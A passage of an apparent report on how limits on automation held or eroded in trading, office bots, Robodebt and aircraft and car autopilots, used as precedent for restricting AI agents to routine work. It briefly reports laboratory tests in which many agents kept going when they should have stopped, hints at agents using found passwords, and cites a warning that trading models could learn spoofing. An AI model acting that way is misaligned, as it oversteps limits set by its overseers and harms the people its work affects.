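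The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim published a model of such a contest in 2015. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise this line of theory, a trader who reacts even slightly faster than others can trade against prices that slower market makers haven't yet updated. Because speed is valuable only relative to rivals, each firm has a reason to pay for more of it even if they all end up in the same order as before, much as in the two-firm game.

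Trading data are consistent with this. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the three days before the Flash Crash and found that when high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. These traders also bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer before the price rose. They may simply have been good at predicting prices, but either way they profited from trading early.

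Trading firms have spent money to act before their competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* describes them paying extra for data feeds and for the right to place their servers in the exchanges' data centers. Scholtus and colleagues report that a message from a server there could make a round trip in less than 100 microseconds. The spending didn't bring the industry lasting gains. The Congressional Research Service report cites a 2016 academic study that found competition had made high-frequency trading less profitable.

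At these speeds, a person who needs one second to approve a trade takes as long as 10,000 round trips. A rule requiring approval for every trade would therefore end this kind of trading.

None of this shows that firms removed safety checks to become faster. The Knight case is at most weak evidence of such pressure. The SEC approved the exchange's new programme on 3 July 2012 for a 1 August start, so brokers that wanted to take part from the first day had four weeks after approval to prepare. However, the SEC blamed Knight's missing procedures rather than its haste.

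### Limits imposed from outside

Since firms had little reason to slow down alone, regulators and exchanges set limits for all of them. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, 34 years after the first electronic order system and six months after the Flash Crash. It requires brokers to have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a clearly wrong price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. Brokers must review these checks regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule limits the damage algorithms can cause without restricting the kinds of trading they do.

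Most of the rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Knight had concluded that it complied, but its assessment mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is evidence that a rule can fail when a firm checks its own compliance, but it isn't evidence that automatic limits fail. In the Citigroup case, the limits that existed stopped hundreds of billions of dollars in wrong orders.

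A *circuit breaker* halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. The one that stopped E-mini trading during the 2010 Flash Crash acts when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price down by more than a set amount, which was 6 index points at the time. During the pause, traders can place or cancel orders, but no trades take place. Trading restarts with an auction. In 2010, the price stabilised after a five-second pause, although the selling algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts left to sell. This suggests the pause gave buyers time to return, but it is one case, and the price might have stopped falling anyway.

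The pause also applied only to the futures, and many individual shares went on falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. In testimony to Congress that month, the chair of the SEC argued for pauses in single stocks as well, to attract more buyers and sellers and let the market find a reasonable price. Pausing one market can affect others. According to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England found that pauses in futures trading may have amplified the sudden fall of the pound in October 2016. Sharp falls also continued in stocks, with the Dow losing more than 1,000 points in early trading one day in August 2015.

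A *kill switch* lets a firm withdraw all its open orders at once. Knight's losses show why one is useful, since its router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Unlike an automatic cap on positions, a kill switch depends on someone noticing the problem and being willing to stop profitable business along with the faulty orders.

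The overall effect of these limits is hard to measure, because rejected orders rarely become news and there is no comparable market without such limits. The cases do suggest that limits last longer when the firm can't change them and its rivals face them too. A trading firm can't switch off the exchange's circuit breaker, and it loses no business by obeying it because its rivals have to stop too. Citigroup chose its own price threshold and could triple it without asking anyone outside the firm. Legally required limits can therefore still loosen over time if the firm decides how strict they are.

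### How far markets resemble offices

Speed is the most obvious difference between a trading algorithm and an invoice agent. A supplier doesn't mind whether a payment leaves at noon or at four, so a company can keep an approval step without losing business. The pressure to remove that step should therefore be weaker than in high-frequency trading.

Trading losses are also unusually easy to see. Knight and Citigroup could calculate theirs to the nearest million, and regulators could trace every order. Errors by an AI agent that processes invoices can stay hidden for much longer. Firms and regulators in finance therefore had better information for correcting their limits than most users of AI agents will have.

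Knight also bore most of the cost of its mistake, since its trading loss was 38 times its penalty. Bearing the cost should encourage restraint, as it does in the two-firm game, but Knight apparently hadn't foreseen this accident, so the possible loss couldn't influence its decisions. If companies underestimate rare failures in the same way, making them liable for their agents' actions will restrain them less than the game predicts.

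Most early trading programs followed fixed rules, while newer ones learn from data. In 2023 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, warned that machine-learning models might learn to manipulate markets without anyone intending it, and said firms must test them rigorously. A model trained only to maximize profit could learn *spoofing*, which is placing and canceling orders to mislead others about demand.

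All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which could stop it within seconds, but nobody can pause every invoice agent in the economy. The nearest equivalent for a single company is its bank, which could refuse payments above a daily total. The agent couldn't change this cap, and the accounts department couldn't raise it by itself in a busy week. But the cap would cover only payments, and an office agent can also delete records and write to suppliers.

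## The history of robotic process automation

Unlike sellers of trading software, vendors of *robotic process automation* (RPA) promised that their product would do only dull work, which makes RPA the closest precedent for restricting AI agents to routine tasks. RPA software repeats recorded or scripted steps across ordinary office programs. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (2025) describes the core idea as imitating a user's mouse and keyboard to automate repetitive tasks that follow regular patterns. The "robots", or bots for short, are computer programs.

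### One bot and one invoice

Suppose the invoice company had bought a bot in 2015. An employee who knew the work would have broken it into steps small enough for a program to follow, specifying which window to open, which field to read and where to type the result. The bot would have logged in to the mailbox and the accounting system with its own user name and password, much as a clerk does.

When a bill for 1,200 euros arrives, the bot opens the attachment, copies the purchase order number from the place its script specifies and pastes it into the accounting system's search box. The order is also for 1,200 euros, so the bot types the amount into the payment form and clicks Save. The next bill has no purchase order number. An AI agent might look for the number in the mailbox, but the bot's only instruction for an empty field is to queue the bill for a clerk, with a note of the step that failed.

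With this kind of exception, a bot is safer than the agents in the laboratory tests, many of which carried on when they should have stopped. It doesn't look for a way round the obstacle or try a password from a shared folder unless someone has scripted that. But it stops only where its script contains a check. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how some customers of O2, a British mobile phone operator, were so keen to get the iPhone that they placed the same advance order several times. A person would probably have guessed that each of them wanted one phone. The bot had no rule against repeated orders, so it sent them several. O2 then had to add "common sense" rules that it hadn't needed when people did the work, because people had applied them without being told.

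A bot can also stop too often. Lacity and colleagues note that a person knows "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" are the same place, but a bot treats them as different until someone programs it to match them. Each such mismatch can send a harmless case to the queue.

### Common paths and rare ones

The length of the queue depends on how varied the work is. Office systems record the steps of each case in an event log, and analysts call each distinct sequence of steps a *variant*. A common rule of thumb is that 20% of the variants account for 80% of the cases. A company can then script the frequent variants and leave its staff the remaining fifth of the cases, which includes most of the variants.

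Real logs can differ greatly from this rule. The log closest to the invoice example comes from a maker of paints and coatings, which released its purchase-order records for the 2019 BPI Challenge, a contest in analysing such data. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Process-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021), the full log covers 251,734 items on orders from 2018. The table uses the random 10% sample in *Prescriptive Business Process Monitoring for Recommending Next Best Actions* (2020). That sample leaves out sequences of more than 30 events. The administrative cases, apparently Italian traffic fines, come from *Navigating Process Mining* (2024), and the hospital cases come from *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026).

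| Log | Cases | Variants | Cases per variant | Share covered by the commonest variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative cases | 150,370 | 231 | 651 | 37.6% by the top one |
| Purchase orders (sample) | 24,900 | 3,255 | 7.6 | – |
| Emergency patients | 1,754 | 884 | 2.0 | 4.3% by the top one, 21.3% by the top ten |

A single script could handle more than 56,000 of the administrative cases. In the emergency department, ten scripts would cover about a fifth of the patients, and covering 80% would take roughly 520. Nearly all of the remaining 365 variants occurred in only one patient each. However, small logs have fewer repeats, and emergency care is not a proposed use for office bots. The purchase orders are more surprising because ordering supplies seems like routine office work, yet each sequence of steps occurred fewer than eight times on average in the sample.

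A rare variant may be harmless, such as two approvals in an unusual order, and a forged invoice can follow the most common path from start to finish. The logs therefore show how much scripting full automation would take, but they are of little use for estimating how many cases could cause harm.

### Telefónica O2

In 2010 O2 tried bots on two simple, frequent jobs, moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and adding a predetermined credit to an account. The bots worked so fast that O2's security team went looking for an intruder. Wayne Butterfield, who ran the back office, nearly lost his job because he hadn't told the IT department about the trial. He later said he would probably do it again, because "I'd rather apologize for something I've done than seek permission".

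By April 2015, O2 had more than 160 bots, each a single software licence. They handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of the back office's total, and did the work of hundreds of people. Lacity and colleagues report a three-year return of 650% to 800%. They present the case as a success for others to learn from, and Blue Prism, which supplied the software, was the launch sponsor of their research. The later journal version, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), gives annual returns of up to 200%, somewhat less than the earlier range implies.

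O2's rule for choosing tasks is better evidence about restraint than its returns are. It automated a process only if that would save the work of at least three full-time staff. If an invoice takes a clerk three minutes, three clerks can process 480 in an eight-hour day. If the invoice company applied the rule to each variant separately, it could script only variants that made up at least 4.8% of its 10,000 daily invoices, so at most 20 could qualify. Clerks would still handle the rest because scripting it wouldn't save enough labor to justify the cost.

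Early adopters of RPA gave little weight to risk when choosing which processes to automate. Lacity and colleagues compare the processes that suit outsourcing with those that suit RPA. They recommend a low compliance risk for outsourcing, but list it as "n/a" for RPA because early adopters considered the risk minimal when every bot action is logged. A log helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't prevent errors such as a bot sending a customer four phones.

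O2 also dropped some human checks. Before it introduced the bots, its staff looked through hundreds of thousands of orders for any that hadn't gone out. The ordering process was 99.99% accurate by then, so O2 stopped the check. At that rate, ten orders in 100,000 go missing, and those customers ring up to complain. Dropping a check is reasonable when the people affected will notice a mistake and can easily get it corrected.

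Evidence on projects that stalled is thinner, partly because vendors have little reason to publicise them. In Outsourcing Journal's *The IT Function and RPA*, Leslie Willcocks, one of the O2 researchers, says 13 case studies from 2015 and 2016 showed considerable benefits but surprisingly slow take-up, which was speeding up by the end. O2's difficulties were technical. At first its bots ran two to three times slower than people, which took about 16 weeks to fix. Later, the machine coordinating them failed when their number quadrupled.

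### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used fixed rules rather than AI. It differed from office bots like O2's, but it shows how a routine calculation can do serious harm when the people affected can't easily get a mistake corrected.

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office knew only what employers had reported, often a single figure for the whole year. Until 2015, staff at the Department of Human Services investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies between the two records each year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payments. The final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), excerpted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes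 the replacement, in which the department would pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past years almost entirely online. If people didn't respond or couldn't explain the difference, the system would spread their income evenly over the period and calculate a debt from that.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all. For the other half she studies, receives benefits and correctly reports no income. Her earnings average A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the department demands part of her benefits back. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, singles out students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

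Such cases were common. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) mentions a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. One of the main arguments for restricting software to routine tasks is that people can test it, and here the department had test results that were very poor. Government lawyers had also warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

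The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact, so officials could expect the system to average the incomes of most recipients. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those in the online scheme. The system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to the report quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

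The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the net cost at A$565 million. The budget package that contained the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion.

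Robodebt also shows that a restriction can be dropped without any improvement in the technology. Staff had seldom used averaging before, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. These conditions made it a reasonable method. The department dropped them to save money. The arithmetic was no easier to automate in 2015 than it had been 20 years earlier.

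Outside checks were slow to stop the scheme. In 2017 the ombudsman reported that it produced accurate debts from the available information. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and continued with the rest. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is true of a human who could open the file and question an employer, as staff once could, but a clerk with a quota of averaged debts to approve would probably have changed very little.

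### From scripts to agents

UiPath, one of the main RPA vendors, began with bots that operated other programs through their screens. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to US investors, calls RPA the foundation of the company's platform but describes a move "from rule-based automation to intelligent agentic automation". UiPath now offers to automate "dynamic, judgment-intensive workflows" as well as repetitive tasks. In February 2026 it released products for loan quality control and for generating and approving price quotes, and it bought WorkFusion, whose AI agents work on financial-crime compliance. Few of these tasks would count as low-risk under the cyber agencies' guidance.

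The sales figures suggest a slower change than the language does. UiPath (2026) reported an annualized renewal run-rate of $1.853 billion at the end of January, up 11% in a year. This is roughly what its current contracts would bring in over a year if customers renewed them. Its managers linked about $200 million of this, or about a ninth, to AI products, according to MarketBeat's *UiPath Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In May, a year after the general release of its agent products, UiPath (2026) described them as "moving from pilot to production".

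UiPath's customer count stayed at about 10,750 while its revenue grew, so the average customer was spending more. UiPath tells investors that agents help it sell more to existing customers, who can now automate complex work that requires decisions. Suppliers therefore have a commercial incentive to encourage scope creep. A company that bought bots for data entry already has the contract, logins and trained staff, which makes it a natural buyer when its supplier suggests another task. UiPath also lists as a business risk that competitors may add AI to their products faster, so vendors clearly feel pressure from rivals even if their customers rarely mention it.

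UiPath acknowledges in the same filing that organisations have adopted AI faster than they have learned to govern it, though it benefits from saying this because it sells tools for governing AI. Its platform could help the invoice company because it lets bots and agents work in the same process. An agent could read an unusual bill and a bot with a fixed script could enter the payment, so the step that moves money would stay rigid.

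### Inability or restraint?

Companies may have kept bots to routine work because they thought it was safer, or because bots couldn't do anything else at an acceptable price. The evidence from O2 favours the second explanation. O2 chose tasks based on staff savings, and Butterfield regretted having automated only a third of transactions when he could have aimed for 70% to 80%. An earlier wave of automation in the 1990s, known as straight-through processing, had tried to remove people from financial transactions altogether, but it worked for only a few processes. By 2018 researchers already hoped that bots could learn to handle exceptions by watching the staff who resolved them.

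Language models made rare cases cheaper to automate. A bot needs a script for each variant, but an agent can attempt thousands of variants with one set of instructions, so a threshold like O2's no longer excludes the rare ones. If caution had been the main reason for limiting bots to routine tasks, cheaper handling of exceptions should have made little difference, because handing judgement to software was still dangerous. But vendors began selling software for tasks that require judgement as soon as they had a product that could plausibly do them.

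The limit has only partly disappeared, however. Most of UiPath's revenue apparently still comes from products other than AI, and many companies run their agents in fixed workflows that resemble a bot's script. These companies could be showing restraint, or they could still be constrained by the technology, since today's agents can handle more than the earlier bots but are unreliable on some exceptions. A vendor's filings can't settle which, because they describe what the vendor hopes to sell rather than what its customers decided against. O2 is also only one company, with a manager who disliked asking for permission, and a bank or a hospital may have been more careful.

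If bots kept to routine work mainly because they couldn't do anything else, those years are poor evidence that companies can hold to a task restriction, because the companies gave up very little by keeping to it. The exception queue is poor evidence too, because a bot fills it automatically whenever a check in its script fails. With an agent, the invoice company has to decide which cases belong in the queue, and it will have to defend that decision every time someone points out that the agent could clear the queue quickly.

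## The history of autopilots in aircraft and cars

Office bots kept to routine work largely because they couldn't do anything else. Airliners are a better test of restraint because they can fly most of a trip by themselves but still carry two pilots. Car makers started selling comparable automation much later, and some relied on drivers to stay within its limits. Both industries describe those limits as *operating conditions*, the circumstances engineers designed an automated function for, such as road type, speed or weather.

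### From holding a heading to landing

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a panel of judges near Paris with his hands off the controls while gyroscopes kept his aircraft level. Early autopilots could hold a heading and keep the wings level, sparing pilots the most tedious part of a long flight. Later ones could also climb to a set height, follow radio beacons and fly the approach to a runway. In 1965 a British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger service. According to the magazine FLYER, an Airbus A350 has since taxied, taken off and landed by itself while its two pilots held their hands over the controls.

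Aviation authorities approved autopilot functions separately. An airline that wants to land automatically in fog needs approval for the aircraft, the runway equipment and the crew's training, even if the autopilot has performed well at cruising altitude. The cyber agencies' phased deployment of AI agents is less strict, because the organisation that saves money by giving an agent more work also decides when the agent is ready for it.

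The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, credits certification with much of the safety of airliners. Airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. Better engines, weather forecasts and training also contributed, so the record can't show how much safety comes from approving each function separately.

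### Air France 447

An autopilot can stop at the right moment and still leave the crew with a problem they can't solve. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings began to disagree. French investigators attributed the false readings to ice crystals that probably blocked the airspeed probes, in a passage from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

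The control system then worked as designed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it rejected the unreliable data, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The captain had left the cockpit, so two startled copilots had to take over.

According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with doubtful speed readings, or called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, their control inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe range. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew didn't recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

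The autopilot did what a task restriction requires of an agent. It detected that its information was unreliable, stopped, and handed the exception to a person, which many of the agents in laboratory tests failed to do. But the crew received the exception just as they lost the automatic thrust and some of the protections. An office equivalent would be an agent that finds a corrupted file, passes 400 half-processed invoices to a clerk who has never entered one, and switches off the check for duplicate payments.

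The accident shows that a company has to design the handover as carefully as the stop, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often such handovers fail. The clerk needs to know what the agent has already done, and the other safeguards should stay on.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

During development of the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers expanded an automated function's role and gave it more authority, whereas nobody had expanded the autopilot's role on Air France 447. The main account of the 737 MAX case is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from interviews and a huge collection of internal records.

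In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, the pilot's control column no longer resisted as smoothly as the rules require.

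Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem. It then chose software called the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At first MCAS had little power and acted only in conditions that almost never occur on passenger flights.

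In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to operate at low speeds.

| | Original design | After the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Smooth control forces in tight, high-speed turns | Also better handling near a stall at low speed |
| Conditions for acting | High angle of attack and high G-force | High angle of attack, including at low speed and normal G-force |
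| Largest stabilizer movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach it at 0.27 degrees a second | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

The last row shows why the higher cap made the pilot's reaction speed much more important. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a false activation, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. Under the original cap, a single activation would have ended before then. After the redesign, it could continue for another five seconds.

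The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second assumption, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the redesign. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015. It never gave the finding to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and no rule specifically required it to.

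#### One sensor

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Such sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. MCAS originally also required high G-forces to activate, so a faulty sensor alone would not have been enough to trigger it. The redesign removed that requirement at low speed.

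In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly counteracted a test pilot's corrections, another engineer asked whether this was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that a false sensor reading required no redesign, because other systems would also react to the failure.

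On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false reading led Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 to crash six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Like Knight and Citigroup, Boeing already knew how to build the missing safeguard. It had previously built a safer MCAS for a military refuelling aircraft. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, had limited power, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

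#### Why the assessment fell behind

MCAS is an unusual example of scope creep because the programme's leaders approved the redesign at a formal meeting, but without making a new decision about its safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds. Boeing had updated other safety documents inconsistently, and nobody had identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload.

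The assessment also contained a questionable calculation. A failure with hazardous effects had to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. The assessment multiplied the system's probability of failure by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of flight conditions, so the system itself could fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This adjustment makes sense only if the failure isn't hazardous in other conditions, yet both crashes began soon after ordinary take-offs. The reviewers noted that using the flight-test guidance in this way wasn't standard practice.

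Boeing had a financial reason to draw little attention to MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the new one without simulator training. In 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function. About three hours after the MCAS redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

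The FAA was poorly placed to notice, because by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, and it later handed over approval of the two safety assessments that covered MCAS. Boeing says it told the FAA many times about the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the new version in test flights. The reviewers concluded that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could have told FAA staff about the change without giving them enough information to assess it.

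Boeing may also have followed the rules. After the first crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in the information from Boeing but no violations. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft certified in 1967. Under the *Changed Product Rule*, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to assess the change and the areas it affects. The reviewers concluded that this process works for separate changes but misses their cumulative effects, a pattern similar to the one in Rasmussen's account of drift.

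The angle-of-attack sensors show how the rule can miss a danger. MCAS didn't alter the sensors, so they needed no new assessment, even though their errors now mattered far more. The reviewers therefore recommended also assessing the areas that affect a change. If the invoice company allows its agent to edit bank details, it should test the unchanged mailbox as well as the editing, because a forged email can now redirect a supplier's payments.

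The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second. In its review of the repairs, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS after the crashes to use both sensors.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

In another part of aviation, a limit on automation has held more firmly. Large airliners need at least two pilots, although manufacturers and airlines have an interest in reducing that number. One proposal, called *extended minimum crew operations*, would have one pilot fly alone for long periods at cruising altitude while the other rested. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, explains that longer rest during the flight would let airlines stretch the limits on pilots' working hours. It says the industry intends to move next to flights with a single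 pilot throughout.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had been studying the idea since 2021. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the research. As part of that work, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluated simulator experiments on pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and during failures.

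The consortium concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" (quoted in African Pilot). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and having no colleague to cross-check decisions. Today's cockpits couldn't reduce these risks enough, even if both pilots were present for take-off and landing.

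EASA paused its work towards new rules, and AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before going further. Dubois, in Aviation Week's *Daily Memo*, called EASA's report a change of heart. The aviation news site AFM (2025) gives some of the credit to opposition from pilots' unions and expects Airbus to continue its research. The unions have jobs to protect, but the finding came from an outside research consortium, and EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for EMCOs and SIPOs* carries a notice that it expresses the consortium's opinion.

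The two-pilot rule is stronger evidence of restraint than the early history of office bots. Although automation can already handle routine work such as landing an airliner, the rule survived because the people who wanted to relax it couldn't show that one pilot would handle the exceptions as safely as two. The rule also applies equally to competing airlines, so none of them can save money by dropping a pilot before the others.

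The pause may not last, and it should end if new cockpits eventually pass the same test. The invoice company could adopt a similar standard. Anyone who wanted to drop the clerk's approval would first have to show that payments would be at least as safe without it, including on days when the agent failed.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Regulators have supervised automation in cars much less than in aircraft. SAE, an engineering organisation, sorts driving automation into levels. Level 2, the partial automation in the IIHS studies, still requires the driver to watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

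Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Tesla's manual described its steering function as intended for controlled-access motorways, but for years the software let drivers use it on many other roads. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

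The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US transport accidents but can't order changes. Two years earlier, after another fatal crash in Florida, it had asked carmakers to build in safeguards that would confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to develop better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. In 2020 the board's chairman complained that Tesla was the only one of six carmakers that hadn't replied.

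The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can demand recalls, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall of every model with any version of Autopilot, with a software update as the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla conceded that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

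When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. Calling the misuse foreseeable places part of the responsibility on the designer. The studies of drivers with partial automation suggest that many won't pay attention, and if the manufacturer can predict that, instructions in the manual aren't enough.

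The same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) covers about 2.03 million vehicles and lists 20 crashes. Among other issues, it addresses drivers' confusion about which mode the car is in and their use of Autopilot in places Tesla didn't design it for. The counts of 13 fatal crashes and 20 later ones don't give an accident rate, because they don't include how far people drove with Autopilot on. They also don't show whether the drivers would have crashed without it.

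Enforcing operating conditions is harder when the car has to judge them itself. Tesla began to rely on cameras alone in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. In a separate investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla started developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023.

#### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million for the Key Largo crash. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, 2026), even though McGee had admitted he was distracted. Tesla argued that it shouldn't have to pay for what a distracted driver did. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

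About $43 million of the award compensates Angulo and Benavides's estate, and $200 million is punitive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million, and Tesla would pay nearly twice that. In the two-firm game, a company restrains itself only if it bears enough of the harm, and an award this large could make up for another accident in which the company pays nothing.

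Spread over the 2.03 million recalled cars, the verdict comes to about $120 a car. If all 13 fatal crashes had led to the same verdict, the total would be about $3.2 billion, or $1,560 a car. A cost of that size could change what a carmaker offers. But most such cases never reach a verdict, and this one took more than six years. A company that gains customers now from a broad system may give little weight to damages it might have to pay years later.

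In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Insurance Journal expected Tesla to appeal. By then Tesla had also avoided a halt to its California sales over its marketing of Autopilot. Regulators, courts and marketing rules all put pressure on the company, but only after people had spent years using the system on roads it wasn't meant for.

### UN Regulation 157

Europe and some other countries took the opposite approach with Level 3 systems, setting operating conditions before anyone could sell the systems. UN Regulation 157 covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which drive the car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Governments adopted it in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, not including the United States.

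The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h and no lane changes, which made the technology "primarily a traffic jam assistant", according to *ALKS* by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. A manufacturer needs approval before it can sell such a system, and software in the car must prevent the driver from using it outside its approved conditions. Within those conditions, the system "performs the driving task instead of the driver", according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

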